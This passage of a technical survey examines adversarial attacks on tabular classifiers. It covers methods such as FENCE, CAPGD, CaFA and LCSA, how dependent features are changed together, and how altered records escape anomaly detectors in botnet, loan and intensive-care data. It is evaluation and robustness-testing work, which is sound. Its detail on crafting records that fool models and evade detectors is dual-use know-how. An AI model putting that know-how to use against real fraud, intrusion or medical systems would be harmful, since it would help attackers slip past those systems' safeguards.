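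The detection rates cover only the records that misled the target. On the Twitter data, random selection succeeded on 25 of the 182 records against gradient boosting and on 5 against the random forest, so its detection rates there are very uncertain. The intensive-care rates are less uncertain because they rest on at least 82 successes per target. Random selection and selection by importance may also succeed on different records. Comparing only the records where both succeed would remove that difference.

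The detection rate leaves out failed attacks, so a tester also has to combine it with the success rate to find the share of attacked records that mislead the model and escape the detector. Against gradient boosting on the Twitter data, choosing features by random-forest importance had the highest success rate, 85.7%. If the autoencoder flagged 25% of those successes, the combined figure would be 64%. Choosing features by XGBoost importance succeeded on slightly fewer records, but the detectors flagged almost none of those successes, so the combined figure would be about 82%.

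The experiment provides little evidence about strongly correlated features. Before training, Itzhakev and colleagues kept only one feature from each group with correlations above 90%, which removed the pairs whose correlations are easiest to break.

### When the attacker controls only a few features

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley and colleagues randomly chose which of the 41 features in NSL-KDD the attacker could control, then let a white-box attack pick the most influential of those. They tried up to 1,500 random subsets of each size on 317 records, for a total of about 17.7 million attacks. They used the records that the model had classified most confidently, which should be harder to attack.

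The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled fewer than about 12 features, and with five it was still slightly under 50%. Restricting the attacker to a random subset of features therefore lowers the success rate much less than one might expect, provided the attacker chooses well among those features.

A random subset is likely to include at least one influential feature. If 10 of the 41 features were influential, five chosen at random would include at least one of them 77% of the time. A subset chosen for weak coupling may be less likely to include one, because the model could rely mainly on the coupled features. The result therefore can't be used to predict how an attack restricted to weakly coupled features would perform.

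Sheatsley and colleagues also built a single perturbation that works on many records. They counted which features their attack changed most often, and in which direction, and applied the n most frequent changes to every record. Changing six to nine features misled most of the tested model types on more than 70% of records. In some cases, changing three features misled a model on more than 80%. They attribute this partly to features whose values are heavily skewed towards one class.

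### Few large changes or many small ones

Small changes add up in a linear model, so changing more features allows each change to be smaller. With k features of equal weight, the largest single change needed for a given rise in the score is proportional to 1/k, and the L2 norm of the whole change is proportional to 1/√k. Changing four times as many features therefore cuts the largest change to a quarter and the L2 norm to half.

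When the weights are unequal, adding features stops reducing the L2 norm sooner. In the earlier example with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, moving the first two features equally gives an L2 norm of 1.41, but moving all three equally raises it to 1.48 because the third feature contributes so little to the score.

Common attacks pay no attention to the number of features. He and colleagues found that the other three attacks they tested, like FGSM and PGD, changed nearly every numeric column. In a breast-cancer table, all five changed at least 29.8 of 30 on average. On the diabetes table, with a logistic regression as the target, the results for four of them were:

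| Attack | Success rate | Features changed, of 8 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| LowProFool | 75.8% | 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| DeepFool | 78.1% | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 75.0% | 8.0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the most features but moved the records the least. PGD had the same success rate, but its changes had an L2 norm four times as large. Ranking the attacks only by L0, the number of features changed, would put the attack with the smallest overall change last.

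Whether a few large changes or many small ones are riskier depends on how the defender checks. If a clerk verifies two of a form's 20 fields at random, a single false field has a 10% chance of being checked, but with ten false fields the chance that the clerk checks at least one is 76%. A detector that checks each column separately would instead miss ten small changes and catch one large one. Against a detector that takes correlations into account, the direction of the changes can matter more than their number, as in the earlier three-feature example.

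Reducing the number of changed features after an attack has finished seems to work poorly. He, Stevens and colleagues, whose attack searches in an autoencoder's compressed representation, tried to undo the least useful changes one at a time. This reduced the number for only one combination of table and model, and they concluded that most of the changes were essential. They also tried penalising the number of changed features during the search. Stronger penalties lowered the success rate, but the average number of changed features stayed between 4.6 and 4.9.

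Neither result rules out a successful attack with fewer features. Their search changed several features from the start, so undoing any one change could make the attack fail, while a search that begins with a single feature may find a different attack that works. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CaFA, an attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues that changed fewer features by smaller amounts than earlier attacks and produced more records that both fooled the model and obeyed the rules of the data.

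### Plotting success against the number of features

An average number of changed features can mislead because it leaves out the failures. Suppose that two selection rules each attack 100 records with at most one, three or seven features:

| Limit on features changed | Success, rule A | Success, rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 7 | 22% | 80% |

If every success uses exactly one, three or seven features, rule A changes 2.3 features per success on average and rule B changes 5.5. Despite its lower average, rule A is the better choice only when the attacker can change no more than one or two features. A plot of success rate against this limit makes the difference easy to see.

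To draw this curve, a tester can note the smallest number of features that must change to flip each record's label. The curve then shows the share of all attacked records whose label can be flipped within each limit, so it never falls as the limit rises. Gressel and colleagues instead plot the success rate when FIGA changes exactly n features, and their curves for tree models sometimes fall. Going from 22 to 26 features raised the success rate against the decision tree but lowered it against the random forest. FIGA splits a fixed total change among the features, so adding features makes each step smaller, and a smaller step may no longer cross the threshold at which a tree changes its decision. A real attacker would use the smaller number of features when it works better.

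The curve also depends on how far each feature may move, so the tester should draw a separate curve for each limit. The same plot should include random selection as a baseline, repeated several times to show how much its results vary. A second set of curves can show the share of attacked records for which the attack succeeds and also escapes the detector.

When counting changed features, the tester should treat all the one-hot columns of a category as one feature and ignore numeric changes that disappear when values are rounded to the column's usual precision. If the attack recalculates dependent features, the tester should report both how many features it selected and how many changed in total. Sheatsley and colleagues include the extra changes their attack makes to satisfy the rules, so their counts are not comparable with those of a study that excludes such changes.

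When the attack uses a surrogate, the plot should continue past the surrogate's first error. Itzhakev and colleagues stopped there, and on the Twitter data most randomly selected changes that caused an error in the surrogate had no effect on the target. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack could keep adding changes until the model is wrong with high confidence, which might help the error carry over to other models. A longer plot would show how many more features that takes, and whether the detector flags the record first.

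## Changing dependent features together

In the earlier three-feature example, raising two strongly correlated features together was almost as hard to detect as raising the uncoupled one, because the change followed their correlation. Several attacks use this by changing coupled features and adjusting the features linked to them. The attacks differ in how they find the adjusted values, and so in what a tester has to know.

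| How the linked features change | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| The attack may also alter the most correlated features | Correlations |
| The attack recalculates them from formulas | Every formula |
| A regression predicts them | A list of dependent features, and genuine records |
| A solver corrects the record until it obeys mined rules | Genuine records, and each column's type and range |
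| The attack passes changes from cause to effect | Genuine records, from which it estimates the causal links |

### Adding correlated features

The simplest method enlarges the set of features the attack may change. Itzhakev and colleagues choose two features at each step and add the feature most correlated with them. The optimiser then sets new values for the whole set.

Adding a dependent feature to the set lets it change but does not ensure that it changes in the right direction. If a model relies on the difference between two strongly correlated features, the optimiser will push them apart, which in the earlier example was even easier to detect than changing one of them alone. Itzhakev and colleagues discourage such changes by penalising the distance between the altered and original records in the surrogate's internal representation.

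They took that penalty from *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020), which defines a record as consistent if its probability, given its label, exceeds a threshold. A record with a year of birth later than the year of death fails this test, even if each year is common on its own. The probability is hard to calculate, so the attack uses the penalty instead. It also moves each altered value to one that its column allows. Mathov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a possible record, so the year of birth could still be later than the year of death.

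Itzhakev and colleagues say this attack adjusts correlated features, but the algorithm in the 2020 version picks each feature by its gradient alone. The attack misled the surrogate on 94% to nearly 100% of records in three tables. Most of the altered records had only one or two changed features, so the attack can't have adjusted many correlated ones. Mathov and colleagues leave it to future work to preserve correlations better and to find a way to measure how well they are preserved.

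### Recalculating from formulas

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, sort dependent features into families whose members have to change together. Each family has a representative feature, which the tester chooses. At each step, the attack does the following:

1. It finds the changeable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative and recalculates the other members.
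3. If the record is now too far from the original, the attack halves the change to the representative and recalculates again.

FENCE handles ranges, ratios, weighted sums, quotients, one-hot columns and the rule that a mean lies between the minimum and the maximum. The tester must define the families of dependent features and their update rules for each application. In a test on botnet traffic, adding 12 network connections changed a prediction from malicious to benign.

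The printed algorithm moves the representative according to its own gradient, which leaves out the effect of the recalculated features. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, so the mean packet length is 100. The model's malicious score rises by 0.001 for each extra byte in the total and falls by 0.05 for each extra byte in the mean. If total bytes is the representative, the algorithm removes bytes to lower the score. Removing 100 bytes lowers the score by 0.1 directly, but it also lowers the mean by 10, which raises the score by 0.5. A tester can avoid this error by adding the two effects before choosing a direction. Each extra byte then changes the score by 0.001 − 0.05/10 = −0.004, so the attack should add bytes.

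*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes CAPGD, a version of PGD that, after each step, resets every feature that has a formula to the value the formula gives. Later steps can then compensate for the reset. But CAPGD applies the distance limit before the reset, so a tester should check the distance again afterwards. For other rules, CAPGD subtracts from the loss a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. It also halves its step size when progress stalls, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

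A second attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then tries MOEVA, a slower genetic search, on the records where CAPGD failed. On a table of phishing web addresses, CAA reduced the accuracy of TabTransformer, a neural network for tables, from 93.6% to 8.9%. CAPGD alone reduced it to 10.9% and MOEVA alone to 18.2%. Across four tables and five networks, CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in 19 of 20 cases.

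Both FENCE and CAPGD share the limits of any hand-made list of formulas, which misses purely statistical links and may be incomplete.

### Predicting dependent values

A tester who knows that a feature depends on others, but not how, can use a regression to estimate its value. Itzhakev and colleagues train one regression model per dependent feature on genuine records, with all the other features as inputs. During the attack, the regression's prediction replaces the feature's old value. They use this method for four features of their intensive-care table. Two are parts of a clinical score whose full calculation needs data that the table lacks, and two are the highest and lowest blood pressure from the same kind of reading. They do not compare the attack with and without this adjustment in their main results, so its benefit is unknown.

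A prediction gives the typical value for similar records, which may be far from the value in the record being changed. Suppose a regression predicts a weight of 75 kg for a height of 175 cm and adds 0.9 kg per centimetre. If a man of that height weighs 95 kg, raising his height to 180 cm and replacing his weight with the prediction would give 79.5 kg, a loss of 15.5 kg. Adding only the predicted change of 4.5 kg to his weight would give 99.5 kg and keep him 20 kg above the prediction for his height.

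Circular dependence causes a worse failure. Suppose features A and B are standardised, have a correlation of 0.9 and are both on the list of dependent features. In a record where both are 0, the attack raises A to 1. If the regression for A runs first, it predicts 0 from the unchanged B and resets A to 0, which cancels the attack. If the regression for B runs first, B becomes 0.9, then A becomes 0.81 and B 0.73, and both keep shrinking towards 0 if the updates continue.

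Itzhakev and colleagues assume that dependent features do not depend on one another, and they leave circular cases as an open problem. However, each of their two blood-pressure features is an input to the other's regression, and nothing in the method stops the predicted minimum from exceeding the predicted maximum. A simple remedy is to let the attack set one feature of such a pair and predict only the other.

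### Projecting onto rules mined from the data

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) mines the rules automatically. Each rule, called a denial constraint, lists comparisons that can't all be true of a pair of records. In the loan table, for example, no applicant can have a larger mortgage and a larger credit-card debt than another applicant but a smaller total debt.

CaFA first runs a form of PGD that respects each column's type and range and tries to change few features. A solver then alters the result until it satisfies the mined rules, while trying to keep the wrong prediction. The attacker needs access to the model's internals and a sample of real data, but not a list of formulas. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used CaFA for their tests on tabular data in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*.

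Mined rules can be weaker than the formulas behind them. For example, a test might change the total from $93,000 to $92,500 for the applicant with a $90,000 mortgage and a $3,000 card debt. The altered record breaks the rule above only if the data include somebody with smaller debts but a larger total, such as debts of $89,800 and $2,900, which sum to $92,700. Otherwise the record passes, because the rules consist of comparisons and can't express a sum.

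The miner can also produce rules from coincidences in the data, and these rules can reject rare but genuine records. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore judge a set of rules by how many impossible records it rejects and how many genuine ones it accepts. They allow a rule a few exceptions in the data so that faulty rows do not eliminate a good rule.

A low attack success rate under such rules does not prove that a model is robust. In an earlier study, Sheatsley and colleagues achieved success rates of at most 60% with another kind of mined rule and concluded that the rules made models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues raised the rate to 87.6% with the same kind of rule by using a better attack.

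### Passing changes from cause to effect

None of these rules determines which column to correct when two conflict. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, use causal direction to decide. For instance, a person's income determines their tax bracket, so changing income should change the bracket, but not the other way around. Their attack, LCSA, learns such links from the data and uses them to update the features that depend on the one it changes.

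LCSA represents the links between features with a structural causal model, which gives every feature an equation whose inputs are its direct causes, called parents, and random noise. The links can't form a loop. LCSA learns ten of these models, each from a different random sample of the rows, and uses a small neural network as the equation for each feature. A penalty discourages loops during training, and afterwards LCSA keeps the strongest 10% of the possible links. That share is arbitrary, since a real table may have more or fewer links.

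The data often can't show which of two linked features affects the other. If height and weight are jointly normal, a model in which height determines weight fits exactly as well as the reverse. The learned links are therefore estimates of cause and effect, and Zhou and colleagues describe them as approximate.

The attack calculates the change to feature j as follows:

δⱼ = νⱼ + average over the ten models of [fⱼ(altered parents) − fⱼ(original parents)]

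Here fⱼ is the learned equation for feature j, and νⱼ is the change that the attack makes directly to that feature. The rest of the feature's change comes from its parents. LCSA passes on only the difference between two predictions, so a man who is heavy for his height remains so when the attack changes his height.

The optimiser searches for the values of ν that raise the classifier's loss most. The gradient for each parent includes the parent's effect on every downstream feature, which avoids the error in the FENCE example. LCSA can therefore also exploit a feature the classifier ignores, if that feature affects others the classifier uses.

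The altered record has to meet two limits:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ γ

The first is the usual limit on distance. In the second, L measures how unlikely a record is under the learned models. Each numeric feature adds to L its squared deviation from the value its equation predicts, divided by twice the noise variance. If all the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, L is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The limit on L applies to each record separately, unlike the average cost derived earlier.

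LCSA takes 20 steps and does not apply the likelihood limit during the first four. After that, it applies a penalty that grows while the record exceeds the limit. The attack represents categories as probabilities, then picks the most likely category at the end. It keeps only records that the classifier mislabels and that meet the likelihood limit.

### A chain of four features

Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA on artificial data with known equations. In their chain dataset, x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁ and x₄ = tanh(x₃), plus a little noise in each. Ignoring the noise, raising x₁ by 0.1 has these effects:

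| Feature | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| x₂ | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| x₃ | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| x₄ | 0.462 | 0.635 | 0.173 |

All four columns change, and every equation still holds. If only x₁ changed, x₂ would be 0.2 below the value its equation gives, and x₃ would be 0.05 below its own.

Changes pass along the links in only one direction, so changing dependent features together does not preserve every correlation. If the attack raises x₂ directly, x₃ and x₄ change too, but x₁ does not, so x₂ no longer equals 2x₁. A detector that uses the correlation between x₁ and x₂ will flag this regardless of which feature causes the other. The likelihood limit discourages such changes but does not forbid them.

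The results below use an L2 limit of 0.5. The structural error is the average deviation from the true equations. In the loop dataset, x₂ affects x₃, x₃ affects x₄ and x₄ affects x₂.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, chain | Structural error, chain | Robust accuracy, loop | Structural error, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.5% | 1.42 | 22.4% | 2.06 |
| CaFA | 18.7% | 0.80 | 29.8% | 1.47 |
| CAPGD | 8.3% | 1.59 | 18.7% | 2.15 |
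| LCSA | 13.9% | 0.14 | 15.3% | 0.64 |

On the chain, CAPGD fooled the classifier more often than LCSA, but its structural error was 11 times as large. CAPGD preserves only the formulas a tester supplies, and noisy relations like these are not exact formulas. On the loop, LCSA left the classifier with the lowest accuracy and had the lowest structural error, but that error was more than four times as large as on the chain. LCSA has to leave out at least one link to break the loop, so it does not solve circular dependence.

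Zhou and colleagues do not report recalculating the correct labels after changing the features, so the accuracy figures for every attack in the table may count some correct predictions as errors. In the chain data, the correct label is 1 when x₃ + ln(x₂ + 1) is at most 1, and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, this sum rises from 0.84 to 1.22, so the correct label changes from 1 to 0. A classifier that changes its answer from 1 to 0 is therefore right, and the altered record is not an adversarial example.

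Real tables can have the same problem. An applicant who actually earns more and has held a job for longer may be more likely to repay, which could change the correct label. If the applicant only enters false figures, the correct label stays the same.

### Results on real tables

Zhou and colleagues attacked five neural networks on each of five tables, with an L2 or L-infinity limit of 0.5 on columns scaled from 0 to 1. LCSA produced the lowest robust accuracy in 41 of the 50 settings and tied in four others, where no attack had any effect.

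The next table gives robust accuracy under the L2 limit, averaged over the five networks. The second figure in each cell is the share of successful examples that an isolation forest flagged.

| Table | Accuracy on unaltered records | CaFA | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 93.4% | 39.7%, 32.7% | 34.8%, 61.4% | 10.0%, 19.4% |
| Loans | 67.7% | 25.5%, 21.3% | 19.4%, 49.6% | 11.8%, 10.3% |
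| Botnet traffic | 95.9% | 95.9%, 73.7% | 95.9%, 85.6% | 60.1%, 52.9% |
| Intensive care | 76.5% | 54.7%, 63.2% | 47.6%, 78.5% | 40.2%, 33.7% |
| Malware | 95.1% | 92.5%, 39.7% | 91.9%, 62.4% | 88.9%, 23.2% |

On the URL data, LCSA misled the classifier and escaped the detector on about 67% of all records, compared with 36% for CaFA and 23% for CAPGD. On the botnet data, the detection rates for CaFA and CAPGD are based on very few successful attacks, because neither method lowered average accuracy by even 0.1 percentage points.

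Zhou and colleagues do not report how many genuine records the isolation forest flagged, so we can't tell from the rates how normal the altered records looked. An isolation forest is also a weak test of whether the relations between features hold.

LCSA's examples also caused errors in models that provide no gradient. Zhou and colleagues used LCSA to generate examples against TabNet, another neural network for tables, and then submitted them to XGBoost, whose accuracy on the URL data fell from 97.4% to 32.4%. MOEVA's examples reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 37.1%, and CAPGD's reduced it to 51.2%.

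LCSA's lead over other attacks shrinks when the distance limit is small. With an L2 limit of 0.1 and the loosest likelihood limit tested, average robust accuracy on the URL data was 48.2% under LCSA, 59.3% under CAPGD and 64.6% under CaFA. A tester who allows only small changes can therefore expect less benefit from LCSA than in the main results.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Zhou and colleagues count an invalid altered record as one that the model classified correctly. LCSA searches for records that meet the likelihood limit, but the attacks it competes with do not, so the limit can only remove successes from them. Simonetto and colleagues had run CAPGD and MOEVA on the same types of network and with the same L2 budget, but without a likelihood limit. The robust accuracy of TabTransformer in the two studies was:

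| Attack | URLs, no likelihood limit | URLs, with limit | Loans, no likelihood limit | Loans, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | 10.9% | 11.3% | 27.1% | 27.9% |
| MOEVA | 18.2% | 54.1% | 10.7% | 57.2% |
| CAA | 8.9% | Not tested | 7.9% | Not tested |
| LCSA | Not tested | 2.1% | Not tested | 5.1% |

CAPGD did almost equally well in both studies, while MOEVA did far worse in the second. The likelihood limit may have removed many of MOEVA's successes, or the two studies may have run MOEVA differently. Zhou and colleagues left out CAA because they had already tested its two components. But CAA succeeds on any record where either component does, so it is a stronger baseline than either one alone.

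LCSA still compares well with CAA when CAA has no likelihood limit. Under the L2 budget, LCSA leaves models with lower robust accuracy in 13 of the 20 settings that the two studies share, CAA does so in five, and they tie in two. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments that may have enforced the domain rules differently.

The limit is also loose. Zhou and colleagues set γ to the median value of L in the training data, so an altered record's score may worsen by as much as a typical record's whole score. If the 63 features in the URL table followed a linear Gaussian model, a record's squared Mahalanobis distance could rise from 63, the average, to about 125. A detector set to flag 5% of genuine records would flag any record above about 83. Tightening γ from the median to the 10th percentile raised LCSA's average robust accuracy on this table only from 10.0%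 to 14.5%.

The best evidence that passing changes on to dependent features helps comes from a version of the attack that omits this step and treats categories in the same way as LCSA. On the URL data, robust accuracy was 23.3% under this version and 10.3% under the full attack, and 64.4% of its examples met the likelihood limit, compared with 98.5% for the full attack. On the botnet data, robust accuracy was 93.1% without the step and 58.0% with it. A further control would add the likelihood penalty to CAPGD's loss, so that CAPGD also searched for likely records.

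Testers still need known rules when they use learned links between features. On the URL data, 4.1% of LCSA's examples broke a rule of the domain, compared with 23.6% for CaFA and 25.7% for CAPGD. Zhou and colleagues measured these rates before any correction, which puts CaFA and CAPGD at a disadvantage because both rely on correcting the record. On the botnet table, which has 360 rules, 51.5% of LCSA's examples broke at least one, so a tester would still have to recalculate the features that have formulas.

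### When the causal links are wrong

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the causal models. In one artificial dataset, x₁ affects both x₂ and x₃, and x₃ affects x₄. With the learned links intact, robust accuracy was 16.7% and the structural error was 0.08. Deleting 40% of the links at random raised robust accuracy only to 29.5%. When they reversed links instead, robust accuracy stayed below 35%, even though the structural error rose to 9.2.

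They interpret this as a safety margin because the attack still works with an imperfect model. For a tester who wants realistic records, however, the error of 9.2 is a concern. It is more than four times the 2.01 of CAPGD, which uses no information about the causal links. A reversed link makes the attack change features that should have stayed fixed, so a wrong causal model can make records less realistic than having no model, and a tester would see little sign of this in the success rate.

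### Models that no attack affected

On the botnet table, two of the five networks, TabTransformer and STG, stayed 95.3% accurate under every attack Zhou and colleagues tried, with either norm. Simonetto and colleagues had found the same for CAA, even after raising its genetic search to 1,000 iterations. That search doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients alone can't explain the result.

These two models may rely on the 324 of the 756 features that the attacker can't change. A tester could check this by replacing all the changeable features of a botnet record with those of a harmless one. If the prediction stays the same, the model's robustness depends on the assumption that the attacker can't change the other features.

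### Training on structured perturbations

Zhou and colleagues also used LCSA for adversarial training, which teaches a model to give altered records their original labels. For TabTransformer on the URL data, robust accuracy under the L2 limit changed as follows:

| Test | Standard training | Training with LCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered records | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| LCSA | 2.1% | 88.9% |
| CAPGD | 11.3% | 86.7% |
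| CaFA | 17.2% | 85.4% |
| MOEVA | 54.1% | 84.2% |

The protection extended to attacks not used in training, and accuracy on unaltered records fell by at most 3.1 percentage points across all five tables. MOEVA had been one of the weaker attacks before training, but afterwards it was the strongest on all five URL models. Testing these models only with LCSA would therefore have overestimated their robustness.

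Simonetto and colleagues trained the same types of network with ordinary PGD. TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA on the URL data rose from 8.9% to 56.7%, but some other models collapsed. TabNet's accuracy on unaltered loan records fell to zero. None of the models trained with LCSA collapsed, but Zhou and colleagues did not train a matching set with PGD, so the structured perturbations may not be the reason.

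This kind of training also depends on the original labels staying correct. In the chain example, it would teach the model to return 1 for a record whose correct label is now 0.

### When to avoid coupled features and when to move them together

An attack always has to recalculate any feature that an exact formula determines from others. When features are only correlated, a tester should first consider what the assumed attacker can do. For example, padding a packet changes several features at once, so a test of that attack has to change them together. But if an applicant can misstate income while the bank gets job tenure from the employer, the test shouldn't change both, because the applicant controls only income. It should leave income unchanged or change it only slightly.

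If the attacker can change both features, the choice depends on how much the model uses the coupled ones. A tester can measure this by regressing the model's score on the features that the attack would leave unchanged. If those features explain most of the score's variance, as they did for the first model in the earlier example, changing the features together is the better test. If they explain little, avoiding them makes the attack only slightly easier to detect, so learning how the features depend on one another is hardly worth the work.

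Avoiding coupled features is also safer when the table has few rows or the direction of the links is uncertain, because following a reversed link can make records less realistic than ignoring the links would. It is also safer when a joint change could alter the correct label and nobody is available to check it. With enough data and a reliable way to confirm labels, a tester can run both an attack that avoids coupled features and one that changes them together, and count a record as vulnerable if either succeeds.

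## Measuring whether the changed records are realistic

An attack that avoids coupled features and one that moves them together both aim for records that could pass as genuine, and a tester has to measure how close each comes. Dyrmishi and colleagues separate feasibility, meaning that a record obeys the rules of its domain, from plausibility, meaning that it also looks coherent to somebody who knows the data. This is the same as the distinction between validity and realism. Going by titles and abstracts, 23 of the 53 attack studies they reviewed focus on feasibility and only one on plausibility.

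No single number covers both, so a tester needs several measures.

| Measure | What it calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the original | The length of the perturbation, usually L2 | Broken rules and correlations |
| Number of features changed | L0 | How far each feature moved, and whether linked features moved too |
| Rule violations | The share of records that break a known rule | Rules nobody listed, and records that are possible but very unusual |
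| Anomaly rate | The share of single records that a detector flags | Patterns that appear only across many records |
| Distance between distributions | How much the set of altered records differs from a set of genuine ones | A few impossible records in a large set |
| Change in the correlation matrix | How much the correlations between columns differ | Uniform shifts, curved relationships and exact rules |

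### Comparing whole sets of records

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the records in one set would have to move to match another set. For a single column and two sets of equal size, a tester can sort both and average the absolute differences between values of the same rank. If the genuine ages are 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the altered ones are 22, 30, 40 and 50, the distance is 0.5 years.

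Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities instead. A common choice for the similarity of two records is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between them and s is a width that the tester sets. Then:

MMD² = average similarity within the genuine set + average similarity within the altered set − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution, but a badly chosen width s can also make it close to zero. A very large s makes all records look alike, and a very small one makes nearly all pairs look unrelated, so trying several widths is useful.

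A tester can compare the correlation matrices of the genuine and altered sets by averaging the absolute difference in correlation over all pairs of columns.

These measures can disagree badly. In the earlier three-feature example, features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95 and feature 3 is independent of both. Suppose that an attack makes the same change to every record:

| Change to every record | Wasserstein distance | Change in correlations | Flagged by the Mahalanobis detector |
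|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 up by 1 | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| Feature 1 up by 1 | 1 | 0 | 77% |
| Features 1 and 2 both up by 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 12% |

Adding a constant to a column doesn't change its correlations, so the correlation measure is zero for all three changes, including the one the detector flags most often. When every record moves by the same amount, the Wasserstein distance equals the length of the perturbation, so the joint change scores worst of the three even though it follows the correlation in the data.

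Some evaluators calculate the Wasserstein distance one column at a time, which ignores the relationships between columns. If an attack shuffled the values of feature 1 among the records, each column would hold the same values as before, so every distance would be zero, even though the Mahalanobis detector would flag over half of the shuffled records.

Even a distance that uses all the columns together can miss impossible records, because it averages over all the records. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 altered flows have a minimum packet length above their mean, and that correcting each one would take a change of one standard deviation. These ten records add at most 0.01 to the Wasserstein distance. Two random samples of 1,000 genuine values from a normally distributed column would typically differ by about 0.06, so the increase from the ten impossible flows would be too small to distinguish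 from sampling variation.

Altered records can also look realistic individually but not as a group. The attack on NSL-KDD described earlier set the service to IRC in nearly all the records it altered. A single IRC flow is not unusual, so a detector that checks records one at a time may pass them all, but someone who saw thousands arrive together would notice.

### Why a small L2 distance does not establish realism

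A changed record's distance from the original is more useful for judging whether the label still holds than for judging whether the record is realistic. In the loan table, raising the total debt from $93,000 to $93,100 without changing the two debts that make it up is a tiny change, but it makes the record impossible. An attack could instead replace every value in a record with those of another real applicant. The L2 distance might be very large, but the result would be as realistic as any record in the table. It would describe a different person, though, so the original label might no longer be correct.

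Itzhakev and colleagues found the same in practice. Some of their surrogate attacks moved records by very small L2 distances, but the autoencoder still flagged some of the altered records. They conclude that a small L2 distance may not mean an altered record is hard to tell from a genuine one.

### Comparing a record with its new class

An altered record often still resembles the class it came from. Suppose a feature averages 0 in class A and 6 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. An attacker takes a class A record with a value of 1 for this feature and changes other features until the model classifies the record as B. A detector trained on both classes does not flag the value, because many genuine records have a value near 1. Among genuine class B records, however, a value of 1 is five standard deviations below the average.

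For this reason, Itzhakev and colleagues train a separate detector for each class and check each changed record with the detector for the class the model now assigns to it. They call this class-specific anomaly detection. They used isolation forests and autoencoders in this way to measure detection rates for the different selection rules.

To test whether it helps to check altered records against their new class only, they compared this method with checking against all classes. They used SHAP values for this comparison, not the records' own values. For each class and feature, they took the lowest and highest SHAP contribution among genuine training records. An altered record counts as anomalous if at least one of its contributions falls outside the range for its new class. The all-class version compares the record with genuine records of every class. Both versions therefore test whether the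 model reached its prediction in an unusual way, not whether the record is realistic.

The comparison covers seven attacks on four models for each of three tables, or 84 combinations. Class-specific detection flagged more records in 69 of them, the same share in six and fewer in nine. The results for the random forest trained on the video data include the largest gains as well as two of the losses:

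| Attack | Flagged, all classes | Flagged, class-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 0% | 66.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 87.6% |
| Random selection | 13.8% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosting importance | 17.0% | 0% |
| LightGBM importance | 0% | 0% |
| XGBoost importance | 0% | 68.8% |
| Random-forest importance | 0% | 79.0% |

The range for all classes contains the range for each single class, so any contribution outside the wider range is also outside the narrower one. If both versions set their ranges by the lowest and highest values, the class-specific version could never flag fewer records. It did in some cases, so the two versions probably also differed in some other way, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from using a separate range for each class.

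The comparison also lacks false-alarm rates, which matter because narrower ranges will flag more genuine records too. The chance that a new genuine value falls outside the range of n earlier ones is 2/(n + 1). With 100 independent features, about 5% of genuine records would have at least one value out of range if there were 4,000 training records, and 39% would if there were 400. SHAP values are not independent, so the real rates are probably lower, but a small class could still produce many false alarms. The Twitter table has only 544 hateful users, about three quarters of them in the training set.

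Itzhakev and colleagues give false-alarm rates for the isolation forest and the autoencoder, all below 5%. They measured these rates on genuine records of each detector's own class. In use, each detector would also receive genuine records that the model had put in the wrong class. The models were 77% to 80% accurate on the intensive-care data, so roughly a fifth of all genuine records would go to the wrong detector.

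An average detection rate can also hide a large difference between classes. On the Twitter data, the autoencoder detected 50% of the boundary attack's records, all from the same class. The attacked records were split evenly between the two classes, so the autoencoder detected practically all of those in one class and none in the other.

SHAP values and feature values can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attack. When the boundary attack targeted XGBoost on the Twitter data, the isolation forest flagged 100% of the altered records, but only 26.4% had an unusual SHAP value. When a surrogate attack guided by XGBoost importance targeted gradient boosting on the video data, 90.3% had an unusual SHAP value, but the other two detectors flagged almost none. A defender can use both kinds of check, but a tester interested in realism should give more weight to the detectors that use the record's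 feature values.

### Five image attacks on eleven tables

*TabAttackBench* (He et al.) tested five white-box attacks from the image literature against logistic regression and three neural networks on 11 public tables, three of which have categorical features. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD but starts from the original record instead of a random point nearby. Gaussian noise served as a control.

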